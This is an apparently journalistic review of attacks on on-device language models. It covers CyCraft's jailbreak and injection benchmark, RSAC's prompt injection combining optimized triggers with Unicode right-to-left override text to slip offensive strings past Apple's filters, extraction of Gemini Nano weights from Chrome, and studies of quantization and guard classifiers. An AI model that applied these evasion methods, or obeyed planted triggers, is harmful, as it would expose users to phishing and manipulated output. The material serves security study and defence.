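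Apple's tools might offer a more direct route to the main model's weights. According to *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*, the framework lets developers fine-tune LoRA adapters, which are small blocks of extra weights. Training an adapter normally requires running gradient calculations through the main model, so a developer who does this on their own computer needs the main model's weights there in some usable form. It is doubtful that this applies to Apple's current models, because Simon lists the inability to tune the model as a drawback in macOS 27.

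The evidence for Gemini Nano is much stronger, at least for the version in Google's Chrome browser. In 2024, a user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face uploaded a copy described as *gemini nano extracted from chrome* and reported that it ran in MediaPipe, a Google toolkit for running models. The upload includes a 1.78 GB file of weights and a 253-byte configuration file, which is far too small to contain a learned filter. Anyone who runs this copy gets the model and whatever safety training it has, but none of the separate filters that Chrome may apply.

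The page for a second copy, *GEMINI NANO EXTRACTED FROM CHROME CANARY VERSION 128.0.6557.0*, explains that a test version of Chrome stored the weights in the user's own data folder on Windows. Copying them therefore required no special access. An anonymous upload may be mislabeled, but both pages call the file weights.bin, and Android Authority's *Google weighs in on Chrome's weights.bin controversy* (2026) confirms that Chrome's file of that name is Gemini Nano. By then Chrome was downloading the file to desktop computers by default, and users who had noticed several gigabytes of disk space missing asked what it was. Google said that it was adding an option to delete it.

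These copies don't prove that anyone has extracted the model from a phone. *Exploiting PendingIntent Provenance Confusion to Spoof Android SDK Authentication* (2026) notes that AICore restricts access with lists of approved apps and isolates the model from the rest of the system. The model in Chrome may also differ from the one on a particular phone.

On the newest phones, an attacker may not need to break AICore's protection. They can use gradient calculations on Gemma 4, the open model behind Gemini Nano 4, to find attacks, then try them on a phone they own. The two models aren't necessarily identical, so some attacks will fail on the phone, but each failed attempt takes only a few seconds.

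Public weights from a related model can also make a model's hidden weights easier to recover. Some designs keep part of a language model in protected hardware and scramble the weights outside it. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on mobile AI, describes a method called ArrowMatch that recovers the hidden weights by comparing the scrambled ones with public weights from a related model. Google's public descriptions don't suggest that Gemini Nano uses this design.

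*Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review of earlier research, describes a study that extracted 16,500 models from more than 200,000 Android apps. The researchers found that more advanced extraction methods, such as reading a model from memory or inferring it from side effects of the computation, worked on test devices but often failed on real apps. Most of the risk therefore comes from models that vendors leave in readable files, as Google did with SafetyCore and Chrome.

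### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

Publishing the overrides made evasion easier by saving attackers time, but it didn't give them a new ability. An attacker can check a message against the list before sending it and replace any phrase that matches. Without the list, they could submit phrases to Apple's model on their own Mac and note which ones produced an error. RSAC's attack later that year disguised the forbidden text so that the filters didn't recognize it, a method that doesn't require finding a word Apple forgot to list.

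Publication also let people outside Apple examine the rules. They could point out a missing slang term or question why a filter treats a politician's name as unsafe. Developers gained a possible explanation for errors that Apple's framework reports without a reason. Apple could have provided much of this by publishing its categories, as Microsoft does, without releasing the full list of phrases.

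Cryptographers have long designed systems on the assumption that an opponent knows how they work. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, only a key has to stay secret, and the owner can replace it if it leaks. A content filter has no equivalent of a key. The vendor can change its word list, but an attacker who buys the same device can examine the new list too. Retraining a classifier on a successful attack doesn't solve the problem either, because an attacker can generate countless variants of the same input, as Guyomard and colleagues explain. Training on many such inputs helps, but often makes the classifier less accurate on ordinary ones.

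A confirmation step depends less on keeping its design secret. Suppose the mail app shows the recipient and attachment before sending anything and waits for the user to tap a button. The sender of the invoice request can't tap the button even after reading the code, but they can try to persuade the user to tap it.

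## Attacks tested on Apple's on-device model

Files on a Mac can reveal which filters Apple ships, but measuring how often they fail requires attacking the running system. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* lists prompt injection among the risks Apple works to reduce. Two outside groups have published results from attacks. CyCraft, a Taiwanese security company, tested a beta version in June 2025 and scored Apple's model 99.5% for resisting jailbreaks. In April 2026, RSAC published an attack that used planted text and succeeded 76% of the time. It had reported the attack to Apple in October 2025. Both groups tested models older than the AFM 3 generation.

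### CyCraft's benchmark

CyCraft's *A First Look* describes a test on a MacBook Pro running the first beta of macOS 26, soon after Apple opened the model to outside developers. The researchers took three sets of prompts from public research:

- 2,280 jailbreaks, which asked for harmful, unethical or sexually explicit material.
- 196 injections, which tried to override a safety rule in the developer's instructions.
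- 300 extraction queries, which tried to make the model reveal those instructions. Some developers treat them as trade secrets.

The researchers ran the same tests on several models they considered similar in size, including open models from Alibaba, Google and Meta, as well as OpenAI's GPT-4.1-nano, which runs in the cloud. A higher score means the model resisted the attacks better.

| Test | Apple's model with its filters | GPT-4.1-nano | Llama-3.2-3B (Meta) |
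|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 99.5% | 95.7% | 92.9% |
| Injections | 70.4% | 69.5% | 55.1% |
| Extraction | 75.9% | 51.7% | 44.1% |

For the jailbreaks, CyCraft had another OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, judge whether each answer was a refusal and rate how convincing and specific it was. CyCraft converted these judgments to a score from 0 (a complete success for the attacker) to 1 (a refusal or a harmless answer). If the overall score is the average of these scores, Apple's model lost about 11 of 2,280 points, which could mean 11 complete failures or a larger number of partial ones.

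An error from Apple's filters also counted as 1, and most of the jailbreaks ended in such an error before the model had produced any answer. Counting errors this way makes sense for measuring what a user could get out of the whole system. But it makes the score a poor measure of the model's safety training, which CyCraft acknowledges was hard to observe separately. CyCraft gives no score for Apple's model without its filters and doesn't mention any separate filters on the comparison models, so Apple's lead over Llama may come from the filters alone. Repeating the test with Apple's permissive setting would help to separate the effect of the filters from that of the safety training.

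CyCraft doesn't report testing harmless prompts either. A filter that blocked every prompt would have scored 100% on the jailbreak test, so the 99.5% score doesn't measure how often Apple's filters block harmless text, which developers have complained about.

To score extraction, CyCraft found the longest sequence of words that appeared in the same order in both the model's answer and the developer's instructions, and treated a long sequence as a leak. This score would understate leaks in which the model paraphrased the instructions.

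### Injections in the benchmark

Apple's result for injections is much weaker. The system resisted 138 of the 196 attempts (70.4%). GPT-4.1-nano and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B both scored 69.5%, a difference of about two prompts. With a sample this small, the 95% interval for Apple's score runs from about 64% to 76%, so the three models are effectively tied.

GPT-4o-mini also judged this test, deciding whether the prompt had changed what the developer's instructions were meant to achieve. A guardrail error again counted as a success for Apple. The filters probably helped less here than with the jailbreaks, because an order to break a developer's rule doesn't have to contain anything offensive.

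These attacks were direct injections, so the test measures how reliably the model follows its instructions over a conflicting prompt, as Apple designed it to. About seven in ten attacks failed, partly because of the filters.

CyCraft also tested Apple's advice to write important instructions in capital letters. GPT-4o-mini rewrote the safety rules with their key terms in capitals, and the score rose from 70.4% to 76.0%, or by 11 prompts. CyCraft calls this a significant gain and recommends the method to developers. If the two runs were independent samples, the 95% interval for the difference would run from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 14. Because both runs used the same prompts, a paired comparison might be more precise, but CyCraft doesn't report how many prompts' results changed in each direction. Capital letters are easy to add, but 47 of the 196 injections still worked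 with them.

### Jailbreaks that adapt to the answers

The large benchmark used fixed prompts. In a second experiment, the researchers took 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public collection, and had another language model rewrite them. That model received each prompt with the response from Apple's model, then wrote a new version meant to come closer to succeeding. It repeated this until the attack succeeded or reached the attempt limit.

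Apple's system still blocked or refused most of the final prompts. The researchers read the answers and found that 13 of 50 (26%) contained technical detail that an attacker might be able to use. Another five were doubtful.

The successful prompts had changed from openly malicious requests into academic ones. A request for a plan to break into a government database became a request for a framework to simulate such attacks to improve policy. The model gave steps for setting up a practice network, scouting it and simulating an intrusion, along with advice on defence. A request for a tutorial on counterfeit goods became an outline for a materials science paper, which the model wrote with disclaimers about the law.

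CyCraft prints only summaries of the two answers, so it is hard to judge how harmful they are. Security students routinely ask for practice exercises in breaking into networks. The attacker's model had partly changed the question by the end of the rewriting, so some of the 13 answers may be appropriate responses to a legitimate request. CyCraft describes the answers as "not overtly harmful" and declines to call 26% a success rate.

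CyCraft also has a commercial interest in the subject. According to The Sun's *CyCraft launches XecGuard*, a copy of a company press release from July 2025, its new product protects language models against prompt injection, prompt extraction and jailbreaks, the three categories in the test. The product's web page, *Trustworthy Large Language Models by Design*, advertises "Enterprise-Level Defenses" for small models. A later CyCraft promotion, *Japan Weekly BCN Highlights the Defensive Shield for Generative AI*, lists the Apple test as further reading. There is no obvious sign that this interest distorted the scores, since a firm trying to frighten customers would probably not have given Apple 99.5%. However, it may have influenced the choice of categories and the advice that developers should keep testing.

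### How an adversarial trigger works

In RSAC's test, the attacker plants instructions in content that an app processes, because they cannot type into the app itself. For example, an iPhone app might use Apple's model to process emails, web pages and PDFs, and the attacker might control part of one page. The attacker wants the app to show text that Apple's two filters would normally block. They have to make the model follow the planted instructions instead of doing the app's task, and then get the text past both filters.

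Dario Pasquini, one of the researchers behind the test, had already studied how to make a model switch tasks. In *Neural Exec*, Pasquini, Strohmeier and Troncoso (2024) divide an injection into two parts. The payload is the instruction that the attacker wants the model to carry out, and the trigger is the text around it that makes the model treat it as an instruction. People usually write triggers by hand, as a sentence that tells the model to disregard its earlier instructions. Pasquini and colleagues instead used software to search for better ones, and it produced strings of about 15 tokens before the payload and 5 after it. To a person, these strings look like a jumble of unrelated words and scraps of code.

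Suppose an app asks the model to summarize a web page, and the payload planted in the page is a request to name three rivers. A perfect trigger would make the model respond as if someone had asked it only for the rivers. Let *M*(*x*) be the model's answer to a text *x*, *p* the payload, *T*(*p*) the payload with the trigger around it, and *C* the app's full prompt, into which the page goes. The attacker wants

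*M*(*C*(*T*(*p*))) ≈ *M*(*p*)

for every payload *p* and every prompt *C*. The sign ≈ means that both answers carry out the same task, perhaps in different words.

This condition is either met or not, so it doesn't tell the search whether a small change to the trigger has helped. Pasquini and colleagues therefore optimized a probability:

1. They gave the model the payload alone and recorded its answer. This became the target.
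2. They placed the payload and the current trigger inside an app's prompt and calculated how likely the model was to produce the target.
3. They used the gradient to estimate which replacement tokens in the trigger would make the target more likely.
4. They tried a sample of these replacements, kept the best version and started again.

The search usually took 150 to 250 rounds. The calculation gave the most weight to the first words of the target, because a model that has begun to list rivers tends to continue.

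One trigger works for many payloads because the researchers varied the payloads throughout the search. In each round they drew new payloads from about 50,000 instructions and new prompts from about a million combinations, which included summaries, translations, questions and coding tasks. The search would soon have dropped a token that helped only with payloads about one topic, such as rivers. An attacker can compute the trigger once and then put any instruction inside it.

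The trigger also has to work in the middle of someone else's writing, so in every round the researchers inserted it at a random point in a different ordinary passage. Many apps split long documents into pieces, often at line breaks, and give the model only the pieces that best match the user's question. The researchers banned line breaks from the trigger to make it more likely to stay in one piece. The search also favoured triggers that hardly changed how the matching software classified the surrounding passage. In a simulation of such an app with 500-character pieces, the complete attack text reached the model about 80% of the time.

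On four open models, the triggers succeeded 91% of the time on average, and each did at least twice as well as the best of 12 handwritten triggers. The 91% includes cases where the model carried out both the payload and the app's task. Mixtral, one of the four models attacked, also judged whether the attacks succeeded.

A list of known triggers would be a poor defence, because two searches with the same settings but different random starting points produced triggers that shared only 5% of their tokens. The triggers do share some features, including closing brackets and the marks programmers use to end a comment. Pasquini and colleagues think these may lead the model to treat everything before them as finished. Many triggers also contain near-copies of the special markers that show where an instruction begins, although the researchers had barred the search from using the exact markers. An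 app that removes only the exact markers would miss these near-copies.

### Making a trigger for a closed model

The search needs white-box access, but RSAC believes that nobody outside Apple can read the model's weights. RSAC doesn't explain how its researchers obtained a trigger.

The researchers may have made a trigger on an open model and found that it also worked on Apple's. This would have taken some luck, since triggers transfer poorly by default. Pasquini and colleagues made one for OpenChat that did worse than the best handwritten trigger on two of three other open models. Transfer improved a good deal when the search started from a handwritten trigger. The researchers may instead have used a slower search that needs only a model's answers, which the 2024 paper suggests as future work. Apple's tools for training adapters might also have given them usable weights.

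If a trigger made with an open model was enough for the attack, anyone with a good graphics card could probably have made one. AppleInsider's *On-device Apple Intelligence vulnerable to prompt injection techniques* reports that attackers don't need access to the weights of Apple's model. They don't need it to use a finished trigger, but RSAC's account doesn't establish that they can make one without it.

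### Text that looks different to a filter and a person

A trigger doesn't hide the payload, so if the payload contains an insult, the input filter can still detect it and end the call. RSAC's researchers bypassed the filter with an old technique.

Computers store text in the order people read it, and display software arranges Hebrew or Arabic letters from right to left. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes an invisible control character called the right-to-left override. It makes the software display the characters after it from right to left, whatever the language.

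To display the harmless phrase "good morning", for example, an attacker stores the override character followed by "gninrom doog". The display software arranges these letters from right to left, so a person sees "good morning". But a filter works on the stored characters, so a list of forbidden phrases would find no match. A learned classifier would probably also have trouble, since the reversed words break into tokens that were rare in its training data.

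In RSAC's attack, the payload tells the model to output only the override character and the reversed text. The input filter passes the reversed text, the model copies it, and the output filter passes it too. The text becomes readable as an insult only when it is displayed on the user's screen. RSAC reports that the method often got past the model's safety training as well, perhaps because the model was copying letters that it didn't associate with any offensive meaning.

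In this step, the model does not render the text; it receives and returns the letters in reverse order. The trick therefore fails in an app that deletes control characters before displaying an answer, because the user would see only "gninrom doog". Some descriptions of this step are misleading. AppleInsider writes that the reversed text "still renders correctly to the model", and RSAC's own announcement, *Is That a Bad Apple in Your Pocket?*, describes forcing the model to render it correctly.

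Security researchers have known about the override for years, and the RSAC post expresses surprise that it worked on Apple's filters. 9to5Mac's *Researchers detail how a prompt injection attack bypassed Apple Intelligence protections* notes that the researchers succeeded without being sure how Apple had arranged the filters.

The trick works best with words the attacker has already written. To give the attacker dangerous instructions they don't already have, the model would have to compose them backwards, which is hard for a small model. The posts mention bomb-making as a forbidden request, but the example they show in full is an insult that the attacker supplied.

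### The test with 100 prompts

RSAC's researchers prepared three collections for the test. The first contained system prompts, the instructions a developer might give, such as a request to change a text to American spelling. The second contained harmful strings the researchers wrote themselves. The third contained paragraphs from random Wikipedia articles, which stood in for the innocent part of a web page or email. For each attempt, the researchers drew one item at random from each collection, surrounded the disguised string and its trigger with the Wikipedia text, and sent everything to the model through Apple's normal interface.

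RSAC reports an "average attack success rate of 76%" over 100 random prompts. The Register's *Security researchers tricked Apple Intelligence into cursing at users* takes this to mean that 76 of the 100 worked, which would give a 95% interval of about 67% to 83%. But "average" might instead mean that the researchers ran each prompt several times.

The interval accounts for chance in the drawing of the 100 prompts, but not for apps whose instructions or documents look very different from those in the collections. RSAC doesn't give the size of the collections, and if there were only a few harmful strings, the test tried the same ones repeatedly. The posts also omit the operating system version and the rule for deciding whether an attempt succeeded.

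The posts give no separate result for each technique. The researchers could have measured the trigger's contribution by replacing it with a plain handwritten instruction and keeping the reversed text, and the override's contribution by using the trigger with readable insults. About 30% of CyCraft's injections worked on the beta, so a handwritten instruction might have been enough in some of RSAC's cases too. The posts also don't specify whether the 24% failure rate came from the filters or from the model continuing with the app's task.

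RSAC did not publish a repeat of the test after Apple hardened its systems. Petros Efstathopoulos, RSAC's vice president of research, told The Register that the update prevents the attack. Without a new success rate or a description of the change, outsiders can't tell whether Apple now blocks the override, the trigger or both.

### From forced text to private data

The experiment shows that an attacker who could plant text in a page could usually make Apple's model return words they chose, including words the filters should have blocked. This alone could do harm, and RSAC suggests that attackers could use it for phishing.

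RSAC's announcement goes further, warning that an attacker "might be able" to reach health data in SmartGym, a fitness app, or family videos in VLLO, a video editor. The key points at the top of the same post state less cautiously that hackers could manipulate such data. Neither RSAC post describes an attack on SmartGym, VLLO or any other named app.

Data theft requires all three parts of what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta", described in Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy*: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. SmartGym may well have private data, but RSAC doesn't show that the app passes strangers' text to the model or that the model can use the app to send anything out. An attacker could change or delete data without a way to send information out, but only if the app has given the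 model a tool that can make the change.

RSAC didn't demonstrate that planted instructions gain the system's permissions, but some newspapers reported this as fact. El Español's *Los expertos dejan en ridículo a Apple* (2026) said that the instructions ran with all the system's permissions, in effect giving the attacker control of the device. Apple's model runs in a system process, but it returns only text or a request to use one of the app's tools. The app carries out the request with its own permissions, so an injection can't give a summarizer access to the camera if it didn't already have it. RSAC may have encouraged the mistake by announcing that attackers could potentially hijack apps "and the OS itself".

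The Register has the only report of an attack causing an action. It quotes Efstathopoulos as saying his team had "verified" that the attack could add an entry to the user's contacts. He added that an attacker could store their own number under a name such as "mom". The victim might then trust a message from that number.

This would be a more serious result than an insult on the screen, but very little detail supports it. Neither RSAC post mentions the contact. In the quotation, Efstathopoulos doesn't say which app the researchers used, how often the attack worked, or whether the app asked the user to confirm. The researchers could have written a small test app with a tool for adding contacts, which would prove that the model can be made to call such a tool but not that any app in the App Store was vulnerable. Elsewhere in the article, The Register misreported RSAC's estimate of up to a million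 users as a million apps. But the claim about the contact is a direct quotation from the head of the team, so it deserves more weight than the newspaper's paraphrases and is best treated as credible but undocumented.

An attack of this kind may succeed more often than the 76% RSAC measured. RSAC's attempts also had to get an offensive string past the filters, while a request to add a contact, like the invoice request, can be harmful but politely worded, so it needs no disguise. However, the attack could also fail if the model formats the tool call incorrectly.

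### The estimate of exposed users

In its announcement, RSAC estimates that between 100,000 and more than 1 million people were already using apps that could expose them to the attack. The researchers started with the apps that Apple had presented, as of September 2025, as users of its on-device model. They estimated downloads from the number of App Store reviews, assuming that between 0.5% and 5% of customers write a review. They then estimated how many downloads were recent enough to include the version with Apple's model.

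The result depends mostly on the assumed share of customers who write reviews. An app with 10,000 reviews would have 200,000 downloads if 5% of customers wrote one, and 2 million if 0.5% did. This tenfold difference is as wide as RSAC's whole range, which leaves little room for error in the other steps. RSAC does not publish the number of reviews or the share of downloads it considered recent.

The number of people an attacker could have reached may be lower than RSAC's estimate. A person with three of the apps may be counted three times, and an app on an older iPhone can't call the model at all. Most importantly, RSAC counted apps that use the model whether or not they give it text from strangers. A fitness app that comments only on its owner's workouts, for example, gives an outside attacker no way in. The count also left out every app that Apple hadn't chosen to present, which could make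 the true number higher. SecurityWeek's *Apple Intelligence AI Guardrails Bypassed in New Attack* repeats RSAC's range without adding a separate count. The estimate is useful as a rough size for the early audience of these apps.

RSAC's other figure, at least 200 million devices, is larger still because it covers every device that could run Apple Intelligence. The figure comes from an industry estimate of 247 million iPhones shipped in 2025, most of which can run Apple Intelligence.

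RSAC saw no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside its laboratory, but a small number of real attacks could easily have gone unnoticed. The prompts and answers stay on the phone, and a user who sees a strange summary will probably assume the AI made a mistake.

### Why both results can be right

CyCraft's 99.5% and RSAC's 76% measure different things, so they do not conflict. The attacks had different aims, and the attackers had different amounts of freedom to adapt.

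| Test | Source of the attack text | Attacker's aim | Attacker's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyCraft, fixed jailbreaks | Public research | Harmful answers | 0.5% of the points |
| CyCraft, injections | Public research | Breaking a developer's rule | 29.6% of 196 |
| CyCraft, rewritten jailbreaks | A model that adjusted each prompt to the last response | Harmful technical detail | 26% of 50, by manual review |
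| RSAC | Researchers who aimed at Apple's model and filters | An offensive string on the screen | 76% of 100 |

Fixed jailbreaks are usually forbidden requests in recognizable words, which Apple built its filters to detect. CyCraft's high score shows that the filters do this well. RSAC's researchers knew about the filters and disguised the words to get past them. Security researchers call an attack designed with knowledge of the defence an adaptive attack. The same filter can stop nearly all known prompts but very few disguised ones.

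CyCraft's own experiments support the same conclusion. Its fixed jailbreaks almost never worked, but when a second model could adjust the wording after each response, about a quarter of the attempts produced something the reviewers considered worrying. The two results aren't directly comparable, because GPT-4o-mini judged the results of the fixed prompts and people judged those of the rewritten ones. Still, the difference is too large for the scoring alone to explain.

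The closest match to RSAC's test in CyCraft's data is the set of 196 injections. Apple's system failed about 30% of the time on these, even though nobody had optimized the prompts for it. That rate is much closer to RSAC's 76% than the 0.5% figure is. Better triggers and the reversed text could explain the remaining gap, and so could the different tasks, since it is usually easier to make a model repeat one short string than to make it break a safety rule in a way that satisfies a judge.

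The tests also used different versions of the model. CyCraft tested the first beta and warned that Apple might change the model's behaviour before the release. Apple has since replaced the model on its newest systems, and a trigger depends heavily on the weights it was optimized for. Pasquini and colleagues found that triggers for the open model Mistral still worked on five fine-tuned versions of it, but usually did poorly on unrelated models. RSAC's old trigger may therefore not work on AFM 3, even without Apple's fix, in which case an attacker would have to search for a new one.

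## Laboratory tests of small models and small filters

People often claim that small local models are easier to attack than large cloud models. The attacks on Apple's model can't show whether this is true, because nobody outside Apple can build a larger or smaller version of it to attack in the same way. Most of the evidence about size, quantization and small filters comes from open models, which are available in many sizes and which researchers can quantize, retrain or put behind a filter to measure what changes.

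### Small models compared with larger ones

In *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, Wang, He and colleagues (2025) tested 59 open models from 15 families, with 135 million to 5 billion parameters. They used 70 harmful questions, five in each of 14 categories such as fraud, malware and physical harm, and posed them in 12 ways. One was to ask directly. The others included handwritten templates, strings optimized with the model's gradients, rewriting by a second language model, and conversations that start harmlessly and approach the request over several turns. A 13-billion-parameter classifier, which had agreed with people about 93% of the time in earlier tests, judged whether each answer was harmful.

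The average attack success rate was above 40% on 36 of the 59 models. On 22 of them, harmful requests made directly, without an attack technique, succeeded more than half the time.

The researchers also tested two larger open models, and concluded that small models are more vulnerable to plain requests. Their figures for individual models are less tidy:

| Model | Parameters | Success of plain requests | Average over 12 methods |
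|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | 14 billion | 20.0% | 40.6% |
| Qwen3 | 4 billion | 22.9% | 40.5% |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion | 35.7% | 45.2% |
| StableLM 2 Chat (Stability AI) | 12 billion | 18.6% | 51.4% |
| StableLM 2 Chat | 1.6 billion | 75.7% | 68.0% |
| Llama 3.2 (Meta) | 1 billion | 21.4% | 29.1% |
| Gemma 3 (Google) | 0.27 billion | 12.9% | 20.1% |

The small StableLM is much weaker than the large one, but Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters does as well as Qwen3 with 14 billion. The small Llama and Gemma models have better averages than either of the larger models. Across the 59 small models, the rank correlation between size and average attack success was +0.11, on a scale from −1 to +1, which is too weak to distinguish from chance.

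Some very small models score well because they lose track of long, elaborate attack prompts and answer with something irrelevant. Two methods that use such prompts failed every time against the smallest Gemma 3 but succeeded about 90% of the time against the version with 1 billion parameters. Larger models were more vulnerable to both methods, with correlations of +0.44 and +0.50. Models that scored higher on a general knowledge test resisted plain requests better but were more vulnerable to one of the two methods and to conversations that build up gradually. A vendor that ships a more capable on-device model may therefore make elaborate attacks easier, unless it also improves the model's safety training.

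A successful attack on a weak model may also be of little use to the attacker. Many of the harmful answers from the weaker model families repeated the same generic phrases and left out the details someone would need.

Training explains more of the differences than size does. Two versions of MiniCPM have 2 billion parameters each, but one was also trained to prefer highly rated answers. Plain harmful requests succeeded 18.6% of the time without this extra training and 45.7% with it. Wang and colleagues suggest that if the ratings reward helpfulness and cover few harmful requests, the model learns to stop refusing.

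Wang and colleagues found an even larger difference among 1.5-billion-parameter models trained on answers from a bigger model, DeepSeek-R1, or its relatives. Attacks succeeded an average of 28.9% of the time against a model whose training data apparently contained little about safety, compared with 6.7% and 1.6% against two models whose training data included reasoning about harmful requests. Models trained this way may also refuse more harmless requests, which an attack success rate doesn't measure. Developers rarely publish everything they changed between two versions, so Wang and colleagues do not claim that these training choices caused the differences.

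The study largely doesn't test the common claim, because even its largest model, with 14 billion parameters, runs on a good desktop computer. It also covers only jailbreaks, and none of the models had tools or read documents from strangers. The closest comparison for injections is CyCraft's, in which Apple's model did about as well as GPT-4.1-nano, but that cloud model is the smallest of its line.

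### How quantization changes refusals

A 4-bit copy of a model stores each weight as one of 16 values, so every weight is slightly wrong. These errors usually do little harm, because the most likely next token tends to be much more probable than the others.

Refusals can be more sensitive to rounding errors, because the first few words largely decide whether the model refuses. On a borderline prompt, the model may be almost equally likely to begin with an apology or with "Sure". A small rounding error can then change which opening is more likely.

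*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested 45 quantized copies of six open models. In nine copies, refusals of harmful requests fell by more than 10 percentage points while a standard quality score held steady or improved, so a developer who checked only that score would have missed the drop. Seven of the nine used AWQ or GPTQ, two common methods of 4-bit quantization. The worst case was a GPTQ copy of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, whose refusal rate was 68 points lower than the original's.

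That copy's quality score rose by 8.5 points. Throwing away information shouldn't improve a model that much, so the score may have reflected something other than quality. Language models also did all the judging, but the fall in refusals is too large for judging errors to explain, and a second judge confirmed all the dangerous cases.

The effect on refusals depended greatly on the format. Converting the models to Q4_K_M, a 4-bit format for the program llama.cpp, changed the refusal rate by less than 3 points on all six.

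Kaya (2026) ran a more controlled experiment on three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, and found that safety behaviour changed in both directions. The original Llama 3.2 3B complied with 45.0% of 400 jailbreak prompts, and its 4-bit copy complied with 34.8%. The copy also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it had become more cautious without getting better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

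The 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5 3B was less safe than the original, but only when Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant answer and let the model continue. An automatic judge classified 18.0% of the original's continuations as harmful, compared with 24.2% of the 4-bit copy's. Kaya also labelled a sample by hand, without knowing which version had written each answer, and estimated a larger increase. The third model, Qwen3 4B, showed no significant change.

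Kaya then tested whether any change to the weights of the same size would have had these effects. Shuffling the rounding errors among the weights kept their size but destroyed their pattern. The shuffled versions shifted refusals by a few points in either direction, with an average close to zero. Reversing the sign of every error reversed the estimated effect. A change in refusals therefore depends on the particular errors in one build, and the number of bits doesn't predict it. Q4_K_M copies of the two affected models showed no shift.

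An 8-bit copy, which predicts text almost exactly as the original does, was used to check how much the results vary by chance. The judge's verdicts differed on 3% to 10% of the prompts, although the overall rates hardly changed. A screenshot of a quantized model answering a question that the original refused is therefore very weak evidence that quantization weakened the model.

Wang and colleagues found that quantization made Qwen2.5 models slightly more resistant, while Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ quantized versions of Qwen2.5 1.5B produced worse output and refused less often. Both results may be right, because a damaged model that answers a harmful request with nonsense fails a test that counts refusals but passes one that checks for harmful content.

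Software can also quantize the key-value cache, which stores the model's computations about the text so far and takes up memory when a prompt is long. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026), Gemma 2 9B refused 72.8% of harmful prompts with an ordinary cache and 73.1% with a 4-bit cache, but only 13.4% with a 2-bit cache. Several other models also changed little at 4 bits and lost most of their refusals at 2 bits.

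These results may not apply to Apple's larger on-device model, even though it has about two bits per weight. A cache is different from the weights, and the researchers compressed models that had already been trained. A vendor can instead apply the rounding during training, so that the model learns to compensate for it, and can test refusals on the exact file it will ship.

### LiteLMGuard, a filter built for phones

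A separate filter can make up for weak safety training if it is small enough for the device. *LiteLMGuard* (Nakka, Dani and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter with 15 million parameters, a twentieth the size of either model in Apple's safety process. It classifies each prompt as answerable or not, and the app passes only answerable prompts to the language model. The filter doesn't inspect the model's answers. It works with any language model, including one that an attacker has altered to misbehave once a user quantizes it. That attack mainly threatens people who download models from public sites, since operating system vendors supply their own.

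The researchers first tried keyword rules, which failed on varied wording, and then trained classifiers on examples. They took 61 categories of harm from an earlier study. For each category they asked GPT-4o, through ChatGPT, for 20 prompts that it could answer and 20 that it couldn't, 2,440 in all. Because both kinds concern the same subjects, a classifier can't succeed just by recognizing a sensitive subject. But the labels depend on GPT-4o's account of what it would refuse, and its prompts are probably tidier than what people type.

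The best of seven classifiers was ELECTRA, an existing network that analyses text but doesn't write it. It classified 97.75% of the test prompts correctly. The published percentages are consistent with 11 errors in a test set of 488 prompts.

Nakka and colleagues tested the safety of seven quantized open models with and without the filter. They used 170 harmful requests from two public collections, in plain form and inside two published jailbreaks. DeepInception places the request inside nested fictional scenes, and AutoDAN uses software to evolve a persuasive prompt. Without the filter, three models gave unsafe answers to more than 80% of the plain requests.

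The researchers calculated the filter's benefit as

(1 − *u*₁/*u*₀) × 100%,

where *u*₀ is the share of unsafe answers without the filter and *u*₁ the share with it. The average was at least 87%. For a model that had given unsafe answers 80% of the time, this would mean a fall to about 10%. With DeepInception, no unsafe answers remained.

As in CyCraft's jailbreak test, every request was harmful, so the result doesn't measure false positives. The same is true of the 94% filtering accuracy that Nakka and colleagues report, and of their comparison with Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, filters from Meta and Google that are more than 100 times larger. Only ShieldGemma did better overall. The evidence on harmless text comes from the test set of 488, where LiteLMGuard blocked either 1.6% or 2.9% of the answerable prompts, depending on which class the researchers counted as positive.

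The filter was fast on all three phones:

| Phone | Average time per prompt | Range for single prompts |
|---|---|---|
| OnePlus 12 | 132–143 ms | about 95–320 ms |
| Pixel 8 | about 155 ms | about 95–480 ms |
| Samsung S21 | 105–136 ms | about 85–215 ms |

The overall average was about 135 milliseconds, a short delay before an answer that may take several seconds.

Nakka and colleagues report no tests with altered characters, attacks aimed at the filter itself, or harmful instructions inside a document. They published the code and training data, so an attacker could study the filter closely. They trained the filter on short requests, so it is unclear how it would classify a three-page email with one planted sentence. The request to forward an invoice would probably pass even on its own, because it is an answerable prompt.

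### Guard classifiers on fixed tests

Wang and colleagues tested several defences on their 59 models. Llama Guard 3-1B, a relatively small filter from Meta, roughly halved the success of most attacks but reduced the success of one elaborate method by only 2%.

Another filter measured perplexity, which is how unlikely a piece of text is according to a language model. It stopped almost all attacks that add an optimized string of jumbled tokens, because such strings have very high perplexity, but it stopped almost no jailbreaks written in ordinary sentences. A perplexity filter might well detect a trigger like those of Pasquini and colleagues, but an attacker who knew about the filter could search for triggers that read more naturally.

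The researchers also tried splitting the prompt into unusual tokens, which disrupts optimized strings. This reduced average attack success to about 20% for most methods, but it also made models misread ordinary words. One model misread "identity theft" as a garbled phrase about identifying something and gave a harmless answer. The same confusion could also lead to wrong answers to legitimate requests.

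*AprielGuard* (2025), from the software company ServiceNow, compares many filters on two large sets of public tests, one of harmful content and one of jailbreaks and injections. Both sets also include harmless examples.

| Filter | Parameters | Harmful content detected | Attacks detected | Harmless text flagged as an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 (Meta) | 86 million | 2% | 77% | 17% |
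| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | 8 billion | 68% | 37% | 4% |
| ShieldGemma (Google) | 9 billion | 52% | 24% | 6% |
| AprielGuard (ServiceNow) | 8 billion | 89% | 92% | 11% |

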